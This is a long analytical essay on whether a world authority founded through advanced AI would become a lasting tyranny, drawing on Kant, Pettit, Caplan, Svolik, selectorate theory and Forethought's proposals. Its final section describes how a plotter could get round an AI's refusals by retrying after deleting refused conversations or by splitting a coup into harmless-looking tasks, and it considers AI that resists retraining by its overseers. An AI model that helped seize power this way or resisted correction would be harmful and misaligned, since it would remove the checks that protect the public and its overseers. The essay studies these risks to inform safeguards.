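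Kant does not explain why each step follows, but the reasons are easy to supply. A ruler in one capital depends on distant officials whom he cannot watch, and they bend the law to suit themselves. Since he can't rely on the law, he rules by force. People ruled this way get no practice in governing themselves, so when the force fails, nothing else holds society together. Kant thought this outcome so bad that he preferred separate states, even though he regarded that arrangement as a state of war. He hoped that lively competition would keep the states in balance and that trade would give them reasons not to fight.

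The American philosopher John Rawls said he was following Kant when he rejected world government in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his view that it would be either "a global despotism" or a fragile empire "torn by frequent civil strife", as regions fought for their freedom. Kant thought despotism would decay into disorder, whereas Rawls treats the two as alternatives. Rawls uses "world government" to mean a regime with the legal powers central governments normally have, so his objection does not cover a body with only a few powers.

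Pauline Kleingeld argues in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004) that Rawls was not entitled to rely on Kant here. The universal monarchy Kant feared is an empire in which one strong state absorbs the others. He also believed that reason requires states to eventually form a federation with enforceable laws, provided they join freely. Forcing lawless individuals under a government at least gives them laws, but forcing states into a federation can destroy rights their citizens already have, and it overrides those citizens' choices even when the federation's aims are good. *The Law of Nations and the Problem of Supranational Coercion in Kant* points to a passage that fits this reading less well, in which Kant lets states compel one another to leave the state of war. But a state could compel its neighbour to accept a legal settlement without absorbing that neighbour.

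If Kleingeld is right, Kant's objection depends on how the authority formed as well as on its size. A company or government that imposed its rule through superior AI would be doing what he condemned. A coalition of willing members might become the federation he hoped for, but not if the great powers united and compelled everyone else to join, as proposed by the philosopher Thomas Carson, whom Kleingeld criticises.

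### If distance stopped mattering

Kant wrote when a letter from London to Calcutta could take six months. India now has more people than the whole world had then, and it has been a democracy for most of the time since 1947. Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties in 1975 and jailed her opponents, but she called an election in 1977, lost it and left office. So a very large state need not be a despotism. But India's rulers have always needed soldiers to obey them and workers to pay taxes, and rulers with a loyal AI army and an automated economy would need neither.

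AI could also remove most of the remaining difficulty of ruling at a distance. AI officials could apply the same law in every village and send accurate reports to the centre. The law would then not have to weaken with distance, so Kant's reasons for expecting a despotism, and for expecting it to fall, would no longer hold. AI could hold together the empire that Rawls thought would be fragile and the despotic world state that Wendt believes would break up. The result would be either a lasting despotism or a world government that people can live with. Which is more likely depends on who rules and what limits them, and little on the size of the territory.

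Some effects of size would remain. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, in an essay for the Cato Institute, worries that voters would know too little. One vote almost never decides an election, so most people have little reason to study politics. Voters already struggle to follow one national government, and Somin doubts that Americans would understand the problems of Africans or Chinese people any better. But the chance of casting the deciding vote is already close to zero in a country of 100 million, so a world electorate would hardly weaken the incentive to learn. Voters would, however, have more to learn. AI advisers could help if voters could tell whether the people running the advisers had slanted them.

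### A kind ruler whom nobody can remove

People who say that a world authority would be a tyranny may mean that it would abuse its subjects, by killing, imprisoning or robbing them, or that it would dominate them. The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks people are unfree if anyone has arbitrary power over their choices, even someone who treats them gently. Or, like the political theorist Michael Walzer, they may fear that it would reduce the world's cultures to one. Stalin's government did all three, which makes the charges easy to confuse, but they can be true separately. A benevolent AI ruler, for example, could dominate its subjects without abusing them.

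Suppose such an AI governs the world and nobody can remove it. It feeds everyone, prevents wars and never punishes an innocent person. This AI does not abuse its power, but only because the example assumes that it is kind and stays kind, which nobody could be sure of beforehand.

On Pettit's view, the authority's subjects would still be unfree, like slaves who may do as they please only for as long as their good-natured master lets them. Pettit also counts surveillance and intimidation among the ways to control people. Subjects who knew the AI was always watching might censor themselves even if it never threatened anyone.

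A defender of the AI could answer that freedom depends on what others actually stop people from doing, or are likely to. A person with only a one in a billion chance of ever suffering unjust interference from the AI would be safer than the citizen of any democracy. The disagreement is over whether a power that its holder will never use makes anyone less free. Even if it doesn't, people have a practical reason to worry about such a power, because they have no remedy if they have misjudged a ruler they cannot correct.

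The designers might try to satisfy Pettit by making the AI unable to interfere in some parts of life, such as religion, and unable to lift that restriction. It would then not dominate people in those areas. But a few designers would have drawn the boundary for everyone else, and later generations could not move it.

Openness about its rules would not show whether the authority was a tyranny either. In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant proposes that a policy affecting other people's rights is unjust if it can succeed only in secret. For example, a large state that announced a plan to annex a small neighbour would drive other small states to unite against it. He warns that passing this test does not make a policy just, because someone with decisive power has no need to hide anything. A strong enough ruler can say openly that he will execute the leaders of any revolt. A ruling AI could likewise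 publish every rule it followed. People would then know what to expect from it, but its openness would not be evidence that the rules were fair.

Walzer objects that some cultures and most orthodox religions can survive only with a degree of separation that a global state would not allow. He also thinks people value different things, which are best pursued by many independent groups. He calls it a "delusion" to hope that a single agent, whether an enlightened despot or a global state, could pursue them for everyone.

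An AI might preserve different ways of life better than a human bureaucracy would. Bostrom says that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of people pursuing their own goals, and that a good one might deliberately keep different societies going. But it would have to decide which practices to permit. Suppose a religious community keeps its daughters out of school and punishes anyone who tries to leave. The AI must either change the community's way of life or tolerate abuse. The more strictly it protects individuals, the fewer traditional cultures it will leave unchanged. Human governments face the same choice, but they make it differently, so a practice that one suppresses can survive under another.

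The protected cultures would also depend on the ruler's opinion of them. Glen Coulthard, a theorist of Indigenous politics, argues that colonised peoples are not self-determining if they win recognition only on terms the colonising state has set. A culture that survived because an AI judged it worth preserving would be in a similar position. Pettit's objection would therefore still apply even if the AI's rule met Walzer's.

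### What the outside world prevents

Bostrom lists several ways in which other states limit the damage when one state goes bad. A state with a ruinous economy may fall behind its competitors, and foreign armies may invade it. Its people may emigrate, foreign technology may reach those who stay, and the success of other societies may encourage reformers. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures.

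Other countries have sometimes helped end tyrannies. In 1979 Vietnamese troops overthrew the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia, after about a quarter of the population had died in less than four years. That year Tanzanian troops also helped drive Idi Amin out of Uganda. Somin thinks the return of democracy to Spain and Portugal probably helped inspire its spread in Latin America in the 1980s and 1990s.

Somin emphasizes the freedom to leave, which he calls voting with your feet. One person's vote very rarely changes which government they live under, but emigrating nearly always does, so migrants have good reason to learn about the places they might go. Governments also compete for workers and investment, which gives them a reason to limit taxes and improve their policies. This benefits even people who never move.

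This protection is weaker than it sounds, since fewer than one person in 25 lives outside the country of their birth. Many of the people who most need to leave cannot get out or cannot find a country that will take them. Somin, who favours open borders, concedes that a world government might abolish border controls and let people move freely between regions with different laws. This could increase foot voting on every matter it left to the regions.

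Even if a world authority did not become a tyranny, people could not escape its laws by moving elsewhere. Enslaved people in the United States who reached the free states were never fully safe there, and the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required federal officials to help return them to slavery. Thousands went on to Canada, where American law did not apply. Under a world authority with a similar law, they would have had no other country to flee to.

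AI could make foot voting less effective even if the world stayed divided. If machines did most of the work, a government would lose little when its people left, and might even welcome their departure. A world authority would then eliminate less competition between governments, but its subjects would still lose the chance of refuge abroad or rescue from outside.

### Caplan's totalitarian threat

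Bryan Caplan sets out the danger in most detail in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He describes totalitarian governments as trying to turn ordinary selfish people into willing servants. Because people resist, these governments make threats and carry them out on a huge scale. Caplan cites estimates that the Soviet Union killed about 20 million civilians, Nazi Germany 25 million and Maoist China 65 million. He thinks these governments could have stayed in power with only a small part of this brutality.

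In his view, the Soviet and Maoist systems ended because new leaders could see how much better people lived elsewhere and were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Bad government did not bring them down. Stalin and Mao were secure while millions of their subjects starved, and reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good. A regime could protect its future leaders from such doubts by cutting off foreign contact, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But it would then stop learning from other countries and fall behind, until a foreign power could remove it at little risk.

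A totalitarian world government could stagnate for centuries without a rival overtaking it, and its leaders would have no direct evidence that a better life was possible. Brain scans or genetic tests might also help it choose loyal successors by keeping secret sceptics out of the ruling party, and longer lives would make successions rarer. Caplan expects better surveillance to matter less, because after Stalin's death the Soviet Union could keep people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year.

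He estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand years. He also says how this chance would change under various conditions.

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening under extensive government regulation | 10% |
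| The number of countries does not fall in the next thousand years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

Caplan admits that the figures involve guesswork, and they are not based on any calculation. They are also hard to reconcile with his claim elsewhere in the chapter that world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. If a single government would bring a 25 per cent chance of lasting totalitarianism, an overall figure of 5 per cent implies at most a 20 per cent chance that a single government forms. If "likely" means more than an even chance, the overall figure should be above 12.5 per cent.

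The 25 per cent also assumes a democratic start, because Caplan thought the world would move towards a single government democratically or not at all. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* suggests that a breakthrough in a technology such as AI could give one party control of the world. Caplan found this highly implausible, because he thought modern communications would spread the breakthrough before its owner could reshape world politics. Forethought's argument for a world government founded by the first AGI project depends on Caplan being wrong about this spread, at least when growth is explosive. If he is wrong, the 25 per cent is probably too low for such a government, because it would have no democratic institutions for a tyrant to overthrow.

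AI would also solve the problem of succession more simply than brain scans, since rulers could fill the party and the police with machines built to be loyal. But rulers who did not need human obedience would have less reason to terrorise people into it. Caplan thinks drugs or genetic engineering might allow a totalitarian government to be less violent, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. So AI strengthens his case that an unfree world could last, but gives much less reason to think such a world would repeat the mass killings of the twentieth century.

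Caplan concludes that people who want to unite the world against a great danger should ask whether unification is the greater danger. He grants that a small risk of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were really doomed without decisive action. Bostrom has argued that some future technologies might put the world in that position.

### How often would it fall, and how often recover?

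Somin supposes that a democratic world government has a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. At that rate, the risk over a century is 63 per cent. Somin gives it as 37 per cent, which is the chance that the democracy survives. He adds that the yearly chance could be well above 1 per cent, because much of the world's population has little or no experience of democracy.

This calculation leaves out recovery. Dictatorships fall too, as Spain's and Portugal's did in the 1970s. If a democracy has a chance *a* of failing each year, and a dictatorship has a chance *b* of giving way to democracy, the share of time that a government spends as a dictatorship in the long run is

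a / (a + b)

If *a*, the rate at which democracy falls to dictatorship, were 1 per cent and *b*, the rate at which dictatorship returns to democracy, were 3 per cent, the world would spend a quarter of its time under dictatorship. If a loyal AI army and the loss of outside pressure cut *b* to 0.01 per cent, that share would rise to 99 per cent, even though democracy would be no more fragile.

AI might also reduce *a*. Founders could build the authority's police and army to refuse orders from anyone who cancelled an election, and if this worked well enough, democracy would become the form of government that lasts. When both chances are very small, whichever form the authority starts with may last for thousands of years. Starting as a democracy would then matter far more than it has for ordinary states, which often get another opportunity to become democratic.

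### What sovereign states already do

Nearly all the killing that Caplan describes took place in a world of sovereign states. Most victims of the Soviet and Maoist governments were their own citizens, and foreign governments did little to save them. After Vietnam drove the Khmer Rouge from power, the United Nations let them keep Cambodia's seat. The philosopher Charles Jones accepts that a world government might become tyrannical. But he argues that this doesn't show the present system is better than every alternative, because sovereign states often violate their own citizens' rights too.

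States also dominate people who are not their citizens. James Bohman, a theorist of democracy, compares today's democracies to "a thousand tiny fortresses", whose citizens decide whom to admit and how to treat outsiders, while the outsiders have no vote. Powerful states also kill foreigners without answering to them, as Wendt points out. A world state would have no foreigners to dominate in these ways. Anyone who rejects a world state because it would dominate people must also object to much of the present order.

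This is a good defense of a world state whose citizens have some control over it, but not of an authority founded on a technological lead, because everyone outside the founding project would be in the position foreigners are in today. A national project could leave most of humanity in that position, and they would no longer have governments strong enough to bargain for them.

Some philosophers think a world state could protect smaller communities. Nancy Kokaz argues that local ways of life need a global state strong enough to shield them from the excesses of global capitalism. Catherine Lu suggests that under globalisation, states may need a world state to govern themselves effectively. Luis Cabrera has written a book arguing for a world state.

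A federal world state might also protect people from their own governments. Even Rawls thought international organisations might use force against a state for grave human rights abuses. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used troops to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock, and President Eisenhower sent federal soldiers to get them in. But a century earlier, the federal government had served slaveholders by sending back people who had escaped to the free states. Whether a stronger centre protects people depends on who controls it and whether the regions can resist when it does wrong.

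Somin doubts that the regions would keep this ability. In the United States, Canada and Australia, he says, central governments have tended to gain power over time, and constitutional limits often give way in a crisis. Those federations began with members that had their own money, officials and political support. A project that had already disarmed every other state could set up regional governments and a separation of powers, but unless it had given up the means to overrule them, they would last only as long as it chose to respect them.

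A coalition project could come closer to meeting the conditions for a federation if its members kept forces and AI systems of their own. Weaker members could then act together against a stronger one. Pettit recommends this for small states today and prefers it to a world state, which he considers infeasible. The company project looks worst by this standard, since its rulers would begin with no duty to any electorate. A ruling AI would have no homeland to favour and might treat people better than any government has, but its subjects would have even less power over it than citizens have over a human ruler who depends on them.

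How much anyone would lose also depends on where they live now. People in North Korea already have no real vote, no foreign newspapers and almost no chance of leaving, so a decent world ruler could improve their lives enormously while taking little freedom from them. Danes would lose a government they can vote out. If the ruler later turned cruel, neither group could expect help from abroad.

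## Internal checks on its power

A world authority has no one abroad to restrain it, so any restraint has to come from inside. An internal check is anything inside the authority that can stop or reverse its rulers' decisions. Some checks are formal, such as elections, courts that can strike down a law, and federal units whose consent the centre needs. Others are material, because rulers need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who may refuse to cooperate.

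Formal checks on power usually depend on material ones, such as soldiers who can refuse orders. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. The constitution lets a majority of members cancel martial law, and 190 of the 300 got into the chamber and voted to do so. Commanders later testified that Yoon had ordered them to drag the members out, but the troops never did. A robot army that obeyed every order could have emptied the chamber before the vote.

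### How dictators lose power

Dictatorships give some idea of what material checks can do with little help from formal ones. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. The count excludes natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. He could clearly establish how 303 of the leaders fell.

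| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

The insiders came from the ruler's inner circle, government or security forces. They also mattered in some of the uprisings. When crowds in Bucharest turned on Nicolae Ceaușescu in December 1989, he ordered his forces to disperse them. The protests spread, and the army refused to keep using force. Within three days soldiers had arrested him, and after a brief trial they shot him.

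Insiders and foreign armies account for 221 of the 303 cases, but a world ruler guarded by loyal machines would have little to fear from either. Uprisings and public pressure, which account for another 62, would also be much less dangerous. The remaining 20 cases were assassinations, and killing a ruler achieves little if the successor inherits the same machines.

Removing a dictator is different from restraining one. Soviet citizens gained no control over their government when Leonid Brezhnev and his allies pushed out Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. The public benefits mainly when a ruler holds back an order because the generals might rebel, and coup statistics do not measure how often that happens. Baturo and Olar (2026) find that autocrats' survival depends more on routine dismissals and reshuffles than most accounts of their conflicts with elites suggest. A ruler who keeps moving officials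 before they can organise may seldom have to worry about what they think.

Svolik also explains how insiders lose the ability to restrain a ruler. A dictator and his allies may agree to share power, but no independent authority can enforce the agreement, so the allies can only threaten to rebel. Because rebellion is dangerous and they often can't tell how much power he has taken, they may let a small grab pass, which makes the next one harder to resist. After several grabs, he becomes what Svolik calls an established autocrat, whom no ally can credibly threaten. This is rare, but it happens in every kind of dictatorship. Stalin died of a stroke, foreign troops removed Saddam Hussein, and Muammar Qaddafi fell to an uprising, so none lost power to his own circle. AI could let a ruler skip the small grabs by simultaneously replacing the people he depends on.

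### Whom a ruler has to please

Selectorate theory is an attempt to explain why some rulers serve many people and others only a few. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) uses a version in which a country has N residents. The selectorate, S, is the people with a real say in choosing the leader and some chance of joining the leader's supporters. The winning coalition, W, is the supporters the leader cannot do without. In a democracy, the selectorate is roughly the electorate, and the winning coalition is about half of it. In a military regime, the winning coalition might be a dozen generals.

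Leaders can reward their coalition with private goods, such as cash, or with public goods, such as hospitals and free speech, which benefit everyone. The total cost is

pg + Wz

where g is the quantity of public goods, p is their price, and z is the private reward for each member of the coalition. A leader with a billion dollars to spend could give 100 supporters 10 million dollars each. Ten million supporters would get only 100 dollars each, and would probably prefer hospitals. A leader who needs many people therefore has a selfish reason to govern well.

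The larger the selectorate is relative to the winning coalition, the less a leader has to give supporters to keep them loyal. Someone who helps a challenger take over has a W/S chance (coalition size divided by selectorate size) of a lasting place in the new coalition. If the leader needs 100 people and could draw them from 100,000, that chance is one in a thousand, so the current 100 will stay loyal for a modest reward.

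The leader's revenue is

R + Nrf(g)

where r is the tax rate and f(g) is what each resident produces, which rises with public goods because healthy, educated people work better. R is income that needs little work from citizens, such as oil revenue or foreign aid. Public goods such as a free press also help people to organise a revolt, so a leader facing unrest can either suppress these freedoms or offer more of them to calm people down. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested this on real governments. Those with plenty of income like R tended to cut public goods and become more authoritarian under revolutionary pressure. Those without it tended to provide more and to democratise.

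In an automated economy, nearly all revenue would come from sources that don't depend on people's work, so schools and hospitals would no longer increase it. A robot army could also shrink the winning coalition, the group whose support the ruler needs to stay in power, to the few people who controlled the robots. The ruler would then have no selfish reason to provide anything for anyone else.

People might not be poor. If output were a hundred times today's, a ruler who gave away 1 per cent would be giving away as much as the whole world now produces. But the recipients would depend entirely on the ruler's goodwill, which Pettit calls domination.

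*Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, by Mary Gallagher and Jonathan Hanson, questions whether the theory's main concepts fit autocracies. When an autocracy has no working rules for choosing a leader, it is hard to say who belongs to the selectorate, let alone count them. This seriously weakens predictions about what a particular autocrat will do, but does less damage to the general claim that rulers who depend on fewer people have less reason to serve the public.

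### When the state no longer needs its people

A state could stop needing its people without anyone planning it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments serve their citizens partly because they depend on them for taxes, military service and administration. AI takes over these roles one at a time, often because it does the work better or more cheaply, and a country that holds back may fall behind its rivals. As more revenue comes from AI and less from wages, the government gains less by keeping its people healthy, educated and content. Elections may continue, but voters become less able to make a government respect the result. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence over the economy and culture in similar ways, and each loss to make the others worse.

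A world authority would not face one of the pressures in this argument, competition from rivals, so it could keep some human soldiers and officials even if machines were better. For example, it might require a human crew for every weapon, so that any large attack would need thousands of people to agree. Founders who feared their successors could have good reason to do this. But if they had reached power by automating faster than everyone else, they would have to give up part of the control that AI had just given them.

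Oil states provide a partial test. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI by the amount of text it processes, compares a state living off AI with one living off oil. It says most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments do not need their labour. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money pays for generous public services and many government jobs. But citizens of both countries have very little say in who rules them, which suggests that people may lose political power well before they lose their income, and may never lose their income at all.

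The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, doubts that taxes are the crucial link. He thinks ordinary people already have little influence, and that what they have comes from their ability to strike, rebel or not turn up to work if rulers ignore them. On this view, taxing AI firms and sharing out the money would leave the main problem unsolved, because people who don't work have no labour to withhold.

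Accounts of gradual disempowerment also assume that technological progress will continue without interruption, an assumption that *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes. Millions of people who had lost their jobs might interrupt it. But they would have to act before machines could run the power stations and police the streets, and much of the harm might not be visible by then.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, which is almost the opposite of what Kulveit and colleagues predict. It argues that governments control people by threatening them, but nobody can imprison or frighten an AI agent that breaks the law, and that automation would add a growing number of jobless and angry citizens. The argument is good when a ruler's AI systems have goals of their own, but a ruler whose AI is aligned would not need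 to threaten it. And if alignment failed, the AI systems that brought down the ruler might not give power back to the public.

### Keeping control through law and ownership

People can have power without being useful. Pensioners neither work nor fight, yet governments court their votes, and shareholders control companies they don't work for. If every person had a vote and a share in the AI economy, people might keep control of the machines even if the machines did all the work.

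Kulveit and colleagues reply that using one institution to repair another may only shift the burden. A law could give everyone an income from AI, but people would then depend on the state to keep that law in force, just as the state came to need them less. Pensioners today are a minority, and their children work, vote, serve in the army and expect pensions of their own. Shareholders rely on courts and police. These examples show that the law can protect some people who have no material power, but it is much less clear that it could protect everyone once they had all lost that power together.

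Norway fits both sides of the argument. It found large oil reserves in 1969 and remained a democracy, which suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive a large influx of easy money. But Norway still taxes its workers and conscripts its young people, so its government has always depended on them.

The order of events could therefore matter a great deal. *Position* recommends taxing AI before governments lose their incentive to do so. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power after AGI may be possible only beforehand, while nobody knows who will come out ahead. Any such agreement would have to bind the authority after people had lost the leverage they used to negotiate it. A promise alone would not do this, so they would need to keep some of the means of force, or something else the authority could not do without.

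### Armed members that restrain each other

In *The Philadelphian system* (1995), the political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose work on weapons and the size of states Wendt drew on, offers a theory of how this might work. Under what he calls *negarchy*, the members are too closely bound to act as independent states, but no central ruler commands them. His example is the United States from 1787 to 1861. The union had no monopoly of legitimate violence because the states had their own militias, yet the states were not free to act as separate countries.

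James Madison argued in *Federalist* No. 46 that a federal army could not conquer the states. He thought no country could keep more than about one person in a hundred in a standing army, which would give the federal government 25,000 or 30,000 soldiers. The states could oppose them with a militia of nearly half a million. Madison's limit assumes human soldiers, who need food and would otherwise be farming. The size of a robot army depends on factories and electricity, so a government that controlled both could outnumber any militia.

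In *Bounding Power*, Deudney extends the idea to the whole world, which he thinks needs a "mutually restraining world government". In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, Campbell Craig explains why Deudney believes such a government could be weaker than an ordinary state. States build armies and secret services against foreign enemies and can then turn them on their own people. A government of the whole world would have no foreign enemies, so its founders could leave out these institutions.

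Craig doubts that a world government could manage without major weapons of its own. Nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide, and a member that secretly kept a few could threaten all the others. To prevent this, the government would need intrusive inspections and enough force to defeat a member that cheated, and Craig thinks it would end up needing a monopoly on major weapons. He quotes the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, who concluded in 1946 that even a "99% guarantee" against Soviet cheating would be too weak. He also expects Russia and China to reject any such regime led by the United States.

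Large data centres are harder to hide than bombs, but Craig's worry would still apply to AI, because inspectors who could shut down a rule-breaker's data centres could shut down everyone else's too.

Whether the members of a singleton can restrain one another depends on what counts as its decision-making agency. A central government that its members could defeat would not be a singleton, but the members acting together under agreed rules might be. Suppose five governments each control a fifth of the world's military power. Any one that broke the rules would face four times its own strength. No one outside the five could challenge them, so they would be supreme as a group, though not individually.

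An arrangement with five members could fail if three of them joined forces against the other two, and then two of those three turned on the third. Each of the three would have reason to fear being the next victim, which might deter them from plotting. But the states that Qin eventually conquered had the same reason to stand together, and they kept attacking one another.

The balance could also fail if one member grew faster than the others. Under Forethought's growth formula, a three-month lead can become a fourfold advantage in output. A member with four times the output of each of the other four would match them combined. To prevent this, the members would have to share each improvement almost immediately and check that nobody was holding one back. A surprise attack could also upset the balance, because a single software flaw might disable four robot armies in a night, which no one could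 have done to half a million militiamen.

In the United States, slaveholding states used their independence to protect slavery, and the system collapsed in a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people. A federation whose members have their own armies is safer against a tyrant at the centre, but tyranny may survive inside its members, and a quarrel between them can become a war. With AI weapons, such a war could be much worse than the American Civil War.

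### Several governments in charge

Forethought would prefer governments to lead the first AGI project if it could become a world government, because nobody has designed or tested company structures for controlling political power. A chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it, or start ignoring it once AGI had made him powerful enough. A national project in a democracy would at least begin with courts and elections. Forethought thinks a project led by several governments would be safer still, since the others could resist if one became authoritarian.

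Suppose five governments have equal votes, and each has a 10 per cent chance of becoming authoritarian over the next few decades. If the risks are independent, the chance that three or more become authoritarian, and therefore control a majority, is about 0.9 per cent. A project run by only one of these governments would face a 10 per cent risk. Sharing control would reduce the risk less if a common cause, such as mass unemployment, could turn several governments authoritarian at once.

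Internal checks would also depend heavily on how the votes were shared. In the scheme described earlier, the United States would have 52 per cent. For ordinary decisions, the chance of authoritarian control would be at least the chance that the United States became authoritarian, however many partners it had. The partners could still block changes to the AI's goals, but so could the United States, even if those goals proved harmful.

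Forethought would limit membership to democracies, partly because it doubts that the United States would ever give up enough power for a global democracy. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join an AGI project, the figure was 31 per cent. This difference is a reason to expect democratic members to be safer partners, but 31 per cent is still worrying for an institution that might last for centuries.

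If one government tried to take over, its partners would need more than votes to stop it. If every data centre were in one country, that country could send soldiers to occupy them and the others could only protest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry across several democracies. A partner that makes an irreplaceable component can threaten to stop supplying it. This threat works until the project learns to make the component itself, which a superintelligence might do quickly. After that, the partners would need their own forces, and the coalition would need the balance that Deudney describes.

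*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a wider system of checks and balances among the public, the state, companies and AI systems. The paper acknowledges that this proposal presupposes a government structure that can distribute power. An authority that had just defeated every rival would have to create such a structure voluntarily and then leave it strong enough to block the authority's decisions.

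### Fixed and weighted votes

A coalition has to decide how many votes each member gets. Giving every country one vote would favour small countries, and Forethought calculates that about 100 of them would have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Giving every person one vote would be fairer at first, but it could become dangerous once countries can increase their populations at will.

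Suppose one member of a coalition grants citizenship to 10 million digital minds, and the coalition has 100 million other voters. If the digital citizens each copy themselves once a month, their number doubles each month and reaches 160 million after four months, enough to outvote everyone else. Forethought adds that artificial wombs and robot carers could also make biological populations grow quickly, though children would need years to reach voting age.

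Forethought therefore suggests giving each country a fixed share of the votes, weighted at the start by factors such as population. Nobody could then gain power by copying citizens. But Forethought recognises that fixed shares could become very unfair as populations changed. If two countries start with equal voting power per person and one's population grows 1 per cent a year faster, then after a century each citizen of the slower-growing country has 2.7 times the voting power of a citizen of the other, and after a thousand years about 21,000 times.

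Britain once had this problem on a smaller scale. In 1831 Old Sarum, an almost empty hill with a handful of voters, still elected two members of parliament, while Manchester, with well over 100,000 people, elected none of its own. Those who benefited had little reason to change the system. Parliament reformed it in 1832, after rioters had burned Nottingham Castle and many politicians had begun to fear a revolution. Under a world authority with a robot army, underrepresented people could not use the threat of revolt to press for reform.

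A compromise would let each country's share follow its population, but by no more than, say, 1 per cent a year. The shares could then adjust slowly, and no country could win a sudden victory by copying its citizens. This rule would still reward a country for growing as fast as possible.

Any voting rule also needs someone to enforce it after a powerful member loses. The winners could enforce the result if they controlled enough of the authority's machines. Otherwise they would have to hope that the loser accepted it, or that the AI systems had orders to obey the vote and would follow them.

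### A charter that expires

Forethought would also make the first arrangement temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years. It argues that people know too little now to design a good world government, and would do better later with help from AGI. Its model is Intelsat, the organisation that ran the first worldwide system of communications satellites.

Intelsat began in 1964 under an interim agreement that gave Comsat, the company representing the United States, about 61 per cent of the votes. Permanent rules were due by 1970 but took until 1973. Under them, the United States accepted a smaller share, as no member could hold more than 40 per cent of the votes on the governing board.

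The other members had some leverage over the Americans. A telephone call by satellite needs a ground station at each end, so an American satellite was of little use for calling Paris unless the French cooperated. Other governments could also build rival satellites, as France and West Germany were preparing to do. An AI project that had automated the economy and disarmed everyone else would not need their cooperation, and could refuse to negotiate when the date came.

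A temporary charter also needs a rule for what happens if talks on a permanent one fail. Intelsat's interim agreement stayed in force until the permanent one replaced it. If a world authority adopted the same rule, its most powerful member could keep its power by never agreeing to a permanent charter. If the authority's powers lapsed instead, nobody might have legal control of the most dangerous machines. A better rule might reduce the leading member's share of the votes by a few points for each year of delay, which would give it a reason to settle, but only if it let the reductions take effect.

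Help from AGI might also be less neutral than Forethought hopes, because the members would be asking the authority's own systems how to limit the authority. Each member would want AI advisers it had built or at least inspected, and weaker members might have none as capable as the leader's.

### AI systems that refuse

In all these schemes, a ruler who breaks the rules needs somebody to carry out the orders. If that somebody is an AI, its developers could train it to refuse, as the South Korean troops did. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic says that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate. It asks Claude to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if Anthropic makes the request. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process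 is fair, the power remains accountable, and those using it act openly. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of a few things Claude must never do, whatever the argument for it.

The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, said that humanity should remain in control of how people use AI and shape its behaviour. OpenAI also ruled out using its models to undermine human autonomy or participation in civic life. The Spec's highest-ranking rules come from OpenAI, and neither users nor the businesses that build on its models can override them.

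Refusal by AI could be a stronger or much weaker check on power than refusal by people, because copies of one model tend to behave alike. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 helpers, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that none of them does is about 0.004 per cent. If the helpers are 1,000 copies of a single AI that all make the same choice, the plot has a 99 per cent chance of staying secret. Better training could make every copy refuse where many frightened conscripts would have obeyed.

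A colonel who refuses to join a coup may warn others, but a plotter who controls an AI can delete the conversation in which it refused and try again with a different story. If the AI refuses 99 per cent of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is above 99 per cent. The plotter might also divide the coup into tasks that look harmless, such as moving drones to a new base and changing the guards at a television station. To refuse reliably, the AI would need information about what its other copies were doing, a memory of earlier requests and some way to alert people outside the plotters' control.

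An AI that could refuse a government's orders would also need good judgement about when to do so. After a terrorist attack, a government might postpone an election by a month for honest reasons or as the first step towards dictatorship. If the AI refused too readily, it could paralyse a lawful government during an emergency, but if it trusted official explanations, it would be easy to deceive.

The hardest problem is that whoever can train an AI to refuse can usually train it to stop refusing. Anthropic's constitution deals with this only in part. It says that if Anthropic's official processes are engaged in extreme misconduct, Claude should withdraw its help and become passive, but should not deceive anyone, sabotage their work or resist retraining. Anthropic has a good reason for this, since it cannot yet verify that an AI's values are sound, and an AI that fought its overseers whenever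 it thought them wicked could be very dangerous. But a ruler with the time and skill to retrain the AI could therefore remove the check. Rivals, courts and employees can now make that difficult for a company, but a world authority would have no rivals, and it might control the courts and have no human employees.

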